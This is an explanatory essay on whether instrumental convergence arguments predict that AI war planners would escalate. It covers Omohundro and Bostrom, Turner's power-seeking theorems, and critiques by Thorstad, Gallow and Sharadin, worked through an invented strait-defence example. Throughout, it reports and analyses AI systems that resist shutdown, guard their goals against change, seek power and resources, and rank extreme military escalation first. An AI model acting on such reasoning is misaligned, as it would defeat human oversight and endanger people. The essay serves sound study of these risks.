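# Instrumental convergence arguments applied to AI military planners

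## What instrumental convergence means and what an AI war planner is

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will find many of the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying in existence and gaining resources and power. The idea comes from research on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where it is used to explain how a system with a harmless-looking task could still do great damage. Applied to war, it leads to the prediction that an AI system that draws up military plans and ranks them by their chance of success would favor plans that destroy the enemy's capabilities, seize territory and resources, and remove whatever threatens the mission. It would do so whether its orders were to conquer a country or to keep a shipping lane open for a month.

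A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it pursues only because that helps with the final goal. A subgoal is convergent if it helps with a wide range of final goals. An article in Scientific American gives the standard civilian example, a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its own off switch, and even to kill anyone who might interfere. Staying switched on is a convergent subgoal because it helps with almost any errand, whereas finding the coffee machine helps only with fetching coffee.

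A military AI system ordered to keep a strait open to shipping for 30 days would have sweeping mines as a subgoal, but this would not help a system ordered to hold a mountain pass. Fuel, working radios and control of the air would help with both missions, so securing them is a convergent subgoal.

### The thesis in its two classic forms

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was the first to develop the thesis, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In his account, such systems will model their own workings, improve themselves, make their goals explicit, protect those goals from alteration, guard themselves against harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

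Omohundro's running example is a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) argues that a robot can't play chess once somebody has turned it off, so by its own standard being off is a very bad outcome and it will act to prevent it. It will also try to get more computing power and money, because both would help it play better chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives his plainest explanation of how this leads to violence, which is that nothing in the robot's goal gives a negative weight to murder. The robot would keep people away from the switch because that helps it keep playing, but this explains why it would kill them only if its goal also gives no weight to people.

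Why expect a real system to pursue its goal so single-mindedly? Omohundro's answer rests on expected utility, the standard account of how to choose when the results are uncertain. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a walk when there is a 60% chance of rain. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, for an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so carrying it is better. Suppose the values change but keep their order, with 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for a dry walk with free hands. Leaving it at home is now better,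 because it averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Similarly, which military plan ranks first can depend on how heavily the scoring penalizes civilian deaths compared with losing the strait, even if it always treats dead civilians as worse than live ones.

The simplest scoring method gives 1 for achieving the objective and 0 for failing. The sum then equals the probability of success, and no other effect of the plan changes its ranking.

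Omohundro thinks that self-improving systems will come to behave as expected-utility maximizers because anything else leaves them open to loss. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every ticket. Rivals can exploit such preferences, so a system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, the other founding text, is less sure. He points out that an agent loses little by some incoherence if nobody is around to exploit it, and may save itself effort. This dispute matters less for military planning than for AI in general, because planning software is meant to rank plans by a score and engineers can build the maximizing in.

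Bostrom's own version of the thesis is the one that most later writers quote. Some intermediate goals, he says, raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists five:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent that is still around later can usually do more for its goal.
- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent is likelier to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to resist changes to them.
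- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning and better information lead to better decisions.
- **Technological perfection.** Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- **Resource acquisition.** Matter, energy and computing power serve nearly every project.

He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like those people feel. People don't feel a drive to file tax returns, but filing them is a fairly convergent subgoal in modern societies because it avoids trouble that would interfere with most other goals.

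The same paper contains the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends, so a highly intelligent system could have calculating digits of pi as its only final goal. If the thesis is right, we can't assume that an intelligent enough war planner would recognize on its own that an objective was not worth the deaths.

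Neither man's list includes defeating an enemy. Bostrom comes close in his conclusion, where an agent calculating pi has reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if it can, to eliminate potential threats. But he adds two cautions that matter greatly for any military use of the idea. The first is that agents competing with others of similar power may not benefit from expanding, and that such rivals complicate the reasoning in ways he says nobody yet fully understands. War is a contest with rivals, so this caution applies to the ordinary military case. The second is that the thesis predicts an agent's intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, but not its specific actions, such as seizing an oilfield.

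Critics also dispute the inference inside Bostrom's thesis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that he says Bostrom conflates. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even Goal Pursuit leaves open how much power an agent would seek, since most people want a salary but very few want to control the world. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related objection that these scenarios picture an intelligent agent as a unitary optimizer with one overriding goal, when real intelligence has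 to be flexible and opportunistic.

Both objections are good ones about people, and perhaps about general-purpose AI. Against a plan-ranking system they work only if its score has something in it besides success. Where success is all that counts, nothing plays the part of Thorstad's scruples, and whatever is more useful simply ranks higher. (Theorists have also tried to give the thesis exact form for agents with random goals, as in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).)

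### What a planner does

An AI war planner (or "planner") is a system that generates and ranks military plans. Its final goal is the war objective, the result its users tell it to bring about.

Armies already divide this work into four steps, according to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), in which three South Korean researchers propose automating the process. Mission analysis establishes the objective, the constraints and the available resources. Staff then develop several courses of action, which for the strait might include escorting convoys, sweeping mines or bombing the missile batteries on the shore. They analyze each one through wargames, simulations and risk assessments. The last step is to select the most effective course while minimizing risks. This step has two criteria but no rule for how much effectiveness to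 give up to reduce risk, and the umbrella example shows how much a choice can depend on such a rule. The whole process also depends on a forecast of what the enemy will do, and the paper warns that a poor forecast can make the plan fail.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, classify this kind of software as decision support, meaning that it can "generate, evaluate, and rank alternative courses of action" for the people who decide. Decision support systems date back to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees. Wood and his colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another. The convergence argument about planners, for example, doesn't apply to a drone that recognizes tanks in a video feed, because the drone doesn't compare campaign plans.

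A planner may recommend, giving a ranked list to people who choose and issue the orders, or it may command, sending orders to the forces itself. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a recommending planner for the Brazilian armed forces. In this design, a human must approve anything that could affect operational or weapon systems, and each recommendation must come with a justification that the officer can trace back to the data. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, June 2026) reports on a tool that also supplies options to commanders.

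The ranking can be the same in both cases. If destroying every missile site on the coast gives the best odds of keeping the strait open, that option ranks first whether the list goes to an admiral or straight to the fleet. The cases differ in how many steps separate the list from a launch.

A second difference is that Omohundro's chess robot makes the plan, carries it out and keeps what it gains, while in an army the fuel and ammunition go to the troops. A planner could rank capturing a port first without having any use for a port, so repeated plans to seize resources would not by themselves be evidence that the software was gathering power for itself.

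### Two arguments about AI and war

The literature on instrumental convergence already discusses war, but mostly as part of a different argument. In the 2018 book chapter *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI with almost any unbounded goal would eventually arm itself.

Turchin and Denkenberger begin with a self-improving AI whose goals have no limit in space or time, or at least extend to the whole surface of the Earth. Such goals conflict with everyone else's. The AI's owners can switch it off, nation states hold most of the world's power, another team may be about to launch its own AI, and rival AIs may already exist or appear later. To achieve its goals, the AI has to prevail over all of them, and for that it needs weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger apply this to benevolent AI too, since a system that is to protect everyone must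 be able to reach everyone. They argue that even an AI that is not a maximizer will have to act like one with military goals for as long as the struggle lasts, much as civilians become soldiers in wartime, or it will lose to a rival that does.

They expect this process to merge with national defense. An AI that cooperates with its owners has a head start over one that must first escape from them, and the owners most interested in dominating the outside world are likely to be military.

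The conclusion is easier to reach than it sounds because Turchin and Denkenberger define militarization broadly, as creating instruments that can kill an opponent or change his will without negotiations, together with a strategic posture aimed at global victory. Their examples of what an AI might do to rival teams include acts as minor as erasing hard drives and making late-night phone calls to researchers. They also set aside any AI that lacks a subgoal of world domination, because its effect on events would probably be small. This excludes the planner with the strait, whose goal is limited in space and time. Its effect could still be large, because it is backed by a navy.

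Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, distinguished wars for limited aims from wars to crush the enemy completely. Turchin and Denkenberger link their argument to limited wars only by claiming that the two kinds converge, because threatening an opponent's existence is the most powerful way to change his will. They cite the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. This link is weak, because in the same decades the United States fought in Korea and Vietnam without using its nuclear weapons.

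The argument about planners runs in the opposite direction, from an AI that already has a war objective, and usually an army, to what else it would pursue. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a later paper, restates the chapter's claim as one about self-improving AI that turns into military AI "on its own", whereas people make a war planner military from the start. Turchin and Denkenberger's AI also has enemies of its own, beginning with its creators, while a planner's enemies are the ones its government is fighting.

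So neither conclusion implies the other. An AI with limitless goals might well arm itself, but that wouldn't settle what a planner would do when its task is limited to one strait and 30 days. And even if no AI ever arms itself unprompted, a planner that can't improve itself and has no stake in its own survival could still rank completely disarming the enemy first, if that offered the best odds of success in the strait.

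Turchin and Denkenberger separately and briefly discuss planners that people build for war. Strategic planning is first on their list of what an advanced military AI would do, and direct control over the forces is second. They think either function could fail on a global scale without any runaway self-improvement. Their example of a planner failing is advice to strike first now or lose forever. They class this as a failure mode, but if the convergence argument is right, a planner could give the same advice without malfunctioning.

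## The argument in six premises, with an example

Suppose the planner has to keep a strait open for 30 days and has five plans to choose from. Each plan includes everything in the plan above it. The numbers are invented, and they already account for how the enemy would react.

| Plan | What it adds | Chance of success | Gain over the plan above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Escort merchant ships | 0.80 | |
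| B | Destroy the batteries firing on them | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | Destroy command posts and bases on the mainland | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| D | Occupy the coast | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| E | Strike the third state that supplies the missiles | 0.965 | 0.005 |

A planner that counts only success picks E. It would attack another country to gain half a percentage point over D, or one extra success in 200 tries. B already reduces residual risk, the chance that a plan fails, to 0.10. The measures added after B, including an occupation and a second war, reduce it to 0.035.

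The argument that a planner would go this far rests on six premises:

- **P1, Optimization.** The planner ranks plans by how likely they are to achieve the war objective.
- **P2, Fixity.** The objective does not change with events or political judgment.
- **P3, Usefulness.** Disarming the enemy, gaining territory and resources, and removing threats make success likelier, even after everyone else has reacted.
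- **P4, Residual gain.** Modest measures leave a risk of failure that stronger measures would reduce.
- **P5, Underweighted costs.** Human, legal and political costs count for too little in the ranking to offset that gain.
- **P6, Available means.** The planner can order the stronger measures or get people to approve them.

The conclusion is that the planner will choose or recommend these subgoals (disarming the enemy, seizing territory and resources, removing threats) beyond what the war aim warrants. The natural standard for what the aim warrants is what the people who set it would accept if they saw all the consequences. "Too little" in P5 depends on the same standard. So someone who thinks the strait is worth a war with the missile supplier can accept every number in the table and still reject the conclusion.

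### What happens if a premise is false

Without P1, the gain of 0.005 does not affect the planner's choice. A planner might instead imitate the plans that staff officers wrote in past campaigns, and if those officers usually stopped at the batteries, the planner will too. Training can also fail to produce the intended objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization guarantee that a trained model will deviate systematically from its developers' objective, however well they specify it.

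This isn't very reassuring, because a planner that fails to maximize success won't necessarily err toward restraint. Maier and colleagues think nobody can distinguish these deviations from the kind that end in Goodhart's law, where a measure stops tracking what people care about once a system optimizes hard for it, unless someone can describe them mathematically. Small errors don't help much either. A planner whose estimates are off by a percentage point may well rank D above E, even though D still involves occupying a coast.

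P2 matters because governments change their minds. Suppose that on day 10 the enemy offers to let ships through after an inspection, and the government decides that this is good enough. A planner that adopts the new objective will drop most of its list, while one with a fixed objective will keep ranking plans by the original 30-day objective.

The strongest recent support for the argument concerns fixed objectives of this kind. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes brings about a catastrophe. Simple or even random behavior is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence. They start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to write down, so any objective leaves something out, which ties P2 to P1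 and P5. They also find that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and produces valuable results, so a less capable planner could be a better one. It is an open question whether software that plans for one strait is capable enough for the result to apply.

Flexible objectives do not guarantee restraint, though. Governments also expand their aims during a war, and if a cabinet decides on day 10 to keep the coast permanently, an occupation will follow even without instrumental convergence.

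P3 fails if the stronger measures backfire. If bombing the mainland brought fresh enemy forces into the fight, then C, D and E, which all include the bombing, could fall below B. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) gives the general reason to expect P3 to hold: other agents are likely to work against almost any very specific objective, so it may be rational to take away their power to do so. The gunners on the coast and the state that sells them missiles both fit this description. The paper adds a "totalitarian convergence conjecture", that powerful agents whose objectives are certain, open-ended and always increasing will disable or disempower others in all or almost all cases. The conjecture doesn't cover the strait objective, which isn't open-ended because a ship that gets through on day 31 adds nothing, but the reason behind the conjecture still applies.

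If P4 is false, a modest plan already does as well as any plan could. If B and all the stronger plans had scored 0.90, a planner that counts only success would have no reason to prefer E over B or B over E, and the choice would depend on how the software breaks ties.

The case for P5 is that optimizers ignore whatever their objective leaves out. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, points out that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system optimizing it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If the strait objective depends only on ships getting through, it leaves the number of occupied towns and the number of countries at war unconstrained. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase. Such a system might cause major disruption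 for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand", such as an advantage of 0.005.

It is also fragile. If the score deducts more than 0.005 of the value of success for attacking the supplier, D overtakes E, so E wins only if its extra drawbacks count for almost nothing. Getting the planner to stop at B takes larger penalties, because C gains 0.04 over B.

Thorstad doubts that advanced AI would leave out so much. He distinguishes "catastrophic underweighting", where an agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, from "rapid swamping", where it values some other goal so highly that the harm hardly matters. For a planner with a single score, the two are equivalent, because only the ratio between the weights affects the ranking. Thorstad grants that people could badly misstate a goal if they had to write it into the software as a simple instruction, but he doesn't think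 we can assume that advanced systems will get their goals this way. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

P5 is therefore much more plausible for a planner with a handwritten score than for one built on a language model. But one answer about tumors is weak evidence of which plan such a model would rank first when a military staff asks for the one with the best odds.

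P6 fails if the navy has nothing that can reach the supplier, or if an admiral crosses out E. E would still top the list, so the other five premises are enough for a bad recommendation, and P6 determines whether anyone acts on it.

Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step argument about power-seeking AI is Thorstad's main target, calls this side of the problem "option control", meaning control over what an AI is able to do. "Motivation control" shapes what it aims at, which for a planner covers P1, P2 and P5. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he complains that people concentrate on the extreme forms of each, such as an AI that we could trust with any amount of power. Everyday good behavior mostly comes from a mixture of the two. We prevent crime by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it's wrong. Similarly, a score that counts some of the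 harm from E and an admiral who is wary of it could together stop the plan, even if neither would be reliable alone.

### Useful to have, rational to pursue, rational at any price

It's easy to confuse three claims about something like control of the coast:

- It would be useful to have.
- It is rational to pursue.
- It is rational to pursue to a catastrophic degree.

The first two premises are Thorstad's Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. They differ because something can help an agent achieve its goals without the agent pursuing it. Scruples kept Thorstad from robbing a bank, but sacrifices and risks can also deter an agent. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, although the money might be useful, because it isn't worth more to him than the time it would take, and he might fail. Whether something is rational to pursue depends on what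 the agent must sacrifice to try, the chance of failing, the consequences of failure, and the alternatives. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to stop to acquire resources or improve its own mind, because you would wait longer for the milk.

The same gap exists in the strait. Suppose that with the coast already in friendly hands the chance of success would be 0.99. The troops have to land first, however. If a landing works four times in five, and a failed one leaves the chance of success at 0.84, plan D comes to

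0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.96

as in the table, and it beats C's 0.94. If a landing works only half the time, D comes to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.915, and the planner should stick with C. Holding the coast is equally useful in both cases, but trying to take it makes sense only if the landing works more than two times in three.

Thorstad raises the question of degree. He says the argument for AI catastrophe needs "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue things like power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. A war over a strait is much less severe than this, so for a planner, "catastrophic" has to mean something smaller, such as destruction far out of proportion to a month of open shipping.

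An argument that an AI military planner will cause a catastrophe can rely on an ambiguity in the word "incentive". Someone might argue that the planner has an incentive to take the coast because holding it would make success more likely. They might then conclude that the planner will take the coast and do whatever else makes success more likely, such as attacking the missile supplier. But "incentive" could mean that the coast would be useful if the planner's side had it, which is easy to show, or that trying to take it is rational, which depends on the landing. Gallow finds the same ambiguity in informal talk of what an AI "will be incentivised" to do. He calls it a motte-and-bailey, the trick of defending an easy claim while relying on a harder one.

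The step to attacking the supplier needs a further premise. The table shows that success is more likely with E than with D, and its figures already allow for failed landings because they are the chances of success when each plan is attempted. But this doesn't imply that E is worth doing unless only success counts (P1) or everything else counts for almost nothing (P5).

Some people reply that a very capable AI would face few drawbacks in acquiring resources and technology, so it would pursue them where we wouldn't bother. Gallow answers that a drawback is something you don't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of what the AI wants. This is a good answer for an AI with unknown desires, but it is less helpful for a planner, because people choose what goes into the planner's score.

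Supporters of the wider argument about AI accept that the usefulness of power isn't enough to make an AI seek it. Carlsmith compares an AI's best way of seizing power with its best alternative. He asks how likely it is to succeed, how much it values what it would gain, how much it minds the steps along the way, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be without trying. A slight advantage is enough to make the AI try only if taking over is very easy, since it then has little reason to fear failure and can find a route that avoids anything it objects to. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches the compatible conclusion that instrumental convergence is a better predictor for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty.

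In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the point that states seek power without obliterating all their rivals. A state may care at least a little about people in other countries. But they add that deterrence also helps keep the peace between states, and that it works only between powers of roughly comparable strength. The slide is therefore least mistaken when a planner serves a great power against a small coastal state. Against an equal, a planner that reaches for more is more likely to lose the strait.

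### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin finds a gap earlier in the argument. On the usual view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Bostrom's thesis then depends on a claim about what promotes almost any goal, so it needs an account of what "promote" means. The obvious answer is that an act promotes a goal if it raises the chance of achieving it, but this doesn't specify what that chance is being compared with.

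Sharadin tests three baselines on an imaginary academic called Artie, and all of them fail:

- **Doing nothing.** Artie will get a job at Princeton only if he does nothing at all. Doing nothing obviously promotes his goal, but it can't raise his chances compared with doing nothing.
- **Not doing the act in question.** An email to either the chair or the dean will guarantee Artie the job, and if he doesn't write to the chair he will write to the dean. Writing to the chair then makes no difference to his chances, so it doesn't count as promoting his goal even though it guarantees success.
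- **The chance just before the act.** Artie will probably publish regularly, so his chance of tenure stands at about 0.91. Publishing sporadically would give him 0.75, and never publishing 0.001. Publishing sporadically therefore counts as working against tenure, which is absurd.

A version of the last problem arises in the strait example. If the fleet is almost certain to carry out plan D, the chance of success is already near 0.96, so plan B would count as working against the objective because it would lower that chance to 0.90.

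Sharadin's solution is to make promotion a comparison between two acts. Doing X rather than Y promotes a goal if

P(goal, given X) > P(goal, given Y)

The thesis is therefore incomplete until someone specifies Y, and how alarming it is depends on what Y is. Whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, but this is a reason to fear him only if he has no other options. Likewise, acquiring extreme resources *rather than none* promotes almost any goal, but an agent will rarely have to choose between the two. It would be worrying if acquiring extreme resources *rather than moderate ones* also promoted almost any goal, but for many goals it makes no difference. Sharadin can buy a stick of gum as easily with $1 as with $1 million. Even with an open-ended goal such as calculating pi, pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing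 moderate ones and can fail in worse ways.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely, whatever the probabilities. That account fits war poorly, because much of what armies do is preparation. Capturing an empty stretch of coast gets no ships through by itself, so on this account it wouldn't promote an open strait. The planner's score is a probability, so the right account is the one that compares chances.

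It shows what the argument about planners has to establish. Choosing plan E rather than doing nothing promotes keeping the strait open, but that is no cause for worry. The argument needs choosing E rather than D to promote keeping it open, or at least choosing C rather than B, which is the claim in P4. The numbers in the table make that claim true. For a real strait, someone would have to show it from the facts of that war, and Sharadin is right that the general thesis can't establish it.

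Even in the gum example, having $2 is slightly safer than having $1, because a coin can roll into a drain. On the comparative account, any rise in probability counts as promotion. Sharadin suspects that reasons of this kind are usually extremely weak. But a planner that ranks options only by their probability of success has no competing reasons to weigh against them, so it puts E first whether the gain is 0.005 or 0.5.

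## What the theorems on power-seeking prove about a planner with a known goal

Sharadin argued that the general thesis can't show that stronger measures beat moderate ones in a particular war. Several researchers have tried to support the thesis more rigorously by proving theorems about agents and power. The proofs are valid, but most assume that the agent's goal is unknown. A navy knows what it told its planner to do.

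### A ceasefire that nobody can leave

The best-known theorem comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function R assigns a number to every state. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of

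R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the present state, s₁ the next one, and so on. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 cares almost as much about the distant future as about tomorrow.

Suppose the planner has to choose today between accepting a permanent ceasefire and fighting on. Fighting on leads to a later choice between a permanent blockade and a permanent occupation. Leaving the strait aside, suppose also that we don't know what the planner wants, so the reward for each state of the war is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

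Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from state s onward, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

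In the ceasefire, the planner collects the same reward r at every step. Its discounted rewards after the first step add up to rγ/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by (1 − γ)/γ gives r, which averages 1/2. A planner that fights on can pick the better of two endings, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so fighting on gives it more POWER.

Those figures depend on treating all rewards as equally likely. The theorem avoids this assumption by using permutations, the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the states. If the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to the ceasefire, the blockade and the occupation. The 10 goes to the ceasefire in two of them and to the blockade or the occupation in the other four, so a planner that cares only about the long run keeps fighting in four cases out of six.

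"Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favor the action that keeps more options open as favor the alternative. The proof uses the fact that if a reward function makes the ceasefire best, swapping the rewards of the ceasefire and the blockade makes the blockade best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favor the ceasefire can't be a majority. These models usually represent shutdown as a state with no exit, so the same reasoning implies that most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown.

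Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that an agent doesn't need to be optimal to tend to seek power. It is enough that the agent is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to the other. Even a program that picks one of the three endings at random will avoid the ceasefire two times in three. A planner that accepts new objectives from its users is probably retargetable, while software that recommends convoys whatever it is ordered to do is not.

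Whether the ceasefire is permanent matters much more. If either side can resume fighting, a planner that accepts a truce today can still choose the blockade or the occupation tomorrow. If the offer is also about to expire, accepting it is the way to keep all three endings open, so the theorem implies that optimal policies tend to accept. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about a robot in a room with a vase. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Bombing a port also leaves fewer options. Optimal policies therefore tend to avoid irreversible steps, and in war many of these are violent.

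The action with more POWER isn't always the better choice. Turner and colleagues construct a case where one route has a POWER of 3/4 and the other 2/3, but the route with more POWER is optimal only a third of the time because it is usually a detour.

The model also has no real enemy, because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the agent's action. An opponent can appear only as a set of fixed reactions. Turner and colleagues say that nobody yet formally understands when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. They conjecture that very patient agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

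### Thorstad's objections to counting

Thorstad argues that the theorem addresses the wrong premise. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that the AI would try. Similarly, a planner's refusal of a ceasefire doesn't show that it has decided to take anyone's territory.

He also doubts that the problem would last, since it seems easy to fix. The fix is to replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, in which the agent can move around freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. On this reasoning, telling an AI about Dreamland would make it safe. Someone could object that a sophisticated agent would value all those sheep-counting states about equally,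 but that objection abandons the method of counting states, and with it the argument that the agent would avoid shutdown.

The same trick works on the ceasefire if the planner can choose which of three cities will host the permanent talks. There are now three peaceful endings and two violent ones, so the POWER of accepting the ceasefire rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and a peaceful ending is best in three-fifths of the permutations. "Most" goals now favor peace, although nothing about the war has changed and a planner that counts ships has no reason to prefer one city over another.

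Thorstad's most important objection here is that permutations of an agent's utility function don't motivate the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes someone who prefers robbing her, but it isn't evidence about what Thorstad will do. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more permutations that favor crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

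Turner and colleagues correctly say that their results hold even when we know the reward function, but the results then concern the permutations of that function. If the objective is to keep the strait open, one permutation instead rewards a sunken fleet, an objective no government will set. They also note that if the only rewarded state is the one with no exit, that state has the most POWER. So a planner whose known objective is a lasting ceasefire gains POWER, in their sense, by agreeing to one.

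Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward bad power-seeking. That may well be true of war objectives, but it depends on the objectives and the war, and we can't settle it by counting permutations.

### Gallow's three biases

Gallow also starts from ignorance about the agent's goals but draws much weaker conclusions from it. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are random. The value Sia gives to each way the world could turn out is drawn independently, from a distribution that is symmetrical around the same average. Given any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. Biases appear only when there are at least three acts to choose from, or when one choice leads to another.

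Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results tends to have a middling expected utility, because good and bad results offset each other, while an act with one sure result may be wonderful or terrible. When Sia has several acts to choose from, one whose expected utility could be extreme is more likely to have the highest. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of its results, adding them up and taking the square root. A sure thing scores 1 and a coin toss about 0.71. The effect can be small. In his illustration with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

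Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and later choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires lets Sia get the better of two results by its present standards, while changing them leaves only one possible result. If all three results are equally likely to be the best, Sia keeps its desires two times in three.

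The last bias is toward choices that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's games there is a different prize each day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. Sia will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is unlikely to be better than every later one.

This supports only one item on Bostrom's list, goal-content integrity. Gallow finds no general bias toward self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. New technology has unpredictable effects, so the bias against chance may even favor avoiding it. Wanting more choices also differs from wanting to survive. If Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette that leads to another choice if she survives, she will often prefer the roulette.

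The main objection to the proof in Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* came from a reader of an earlier draft that Gallow posted online for comments. The proof compares whole plans, but instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. Suppose there are ten plans for the strait, each equally likely to be best, and nine of them begin with capturing a port. There is then a 90% chance that the best plan begins with capturing the port. The reader proposed a model with a million steps, in which an agent can spend the first step on technology that makes every later step ten times as effective, and argued that most random goals would favor doing so.

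Gallow replied that two opposing biases apply here. More plans begin with the useful step, which favors it, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He didn't know which bias would be stronger in the reader's model. The objection seems right, because comparing whole plans can't settle how most good plans start. Gallow partly concedes this by describing a bias toward later choices.

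Another commenter objected to the assumption that learning one of Sia's values tells us nothing about the rest, arguing that an agent should value similar worlds similarly. A war objective is an extreme case because, if only success counts, every possible month in which the ships get through has the same score, and learning one of those scores tells us millions of others.

### Power as a set of lotteries

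The philosopher Christian Tarsney has a framework that works better when the goal is known. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* he represents the agent's situation as a decision tree, with branches for its choices and for chance events, ending in final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent's power in a given position is the set of lotteries it can reach from there.

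One position is more powerful than another by *inclusion* if it lets the agent reach every lottery the other does, and more. An agent in the stronger position can always choose the lottery it would have chosen in the weaker one, so it never does worse, whatever its goal. It may do no better, because the extra lotteries may be of no use to it.

Under the stronger relation, *interiority*, an agent in the stronger position can take any lottery available in the weaker one and shift a little probability from any outcome with nonzero probability to any other. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it can shift some probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it strictly prefers the stronger position. It will accept some risk of a bad result to get there if the risk is small enough.

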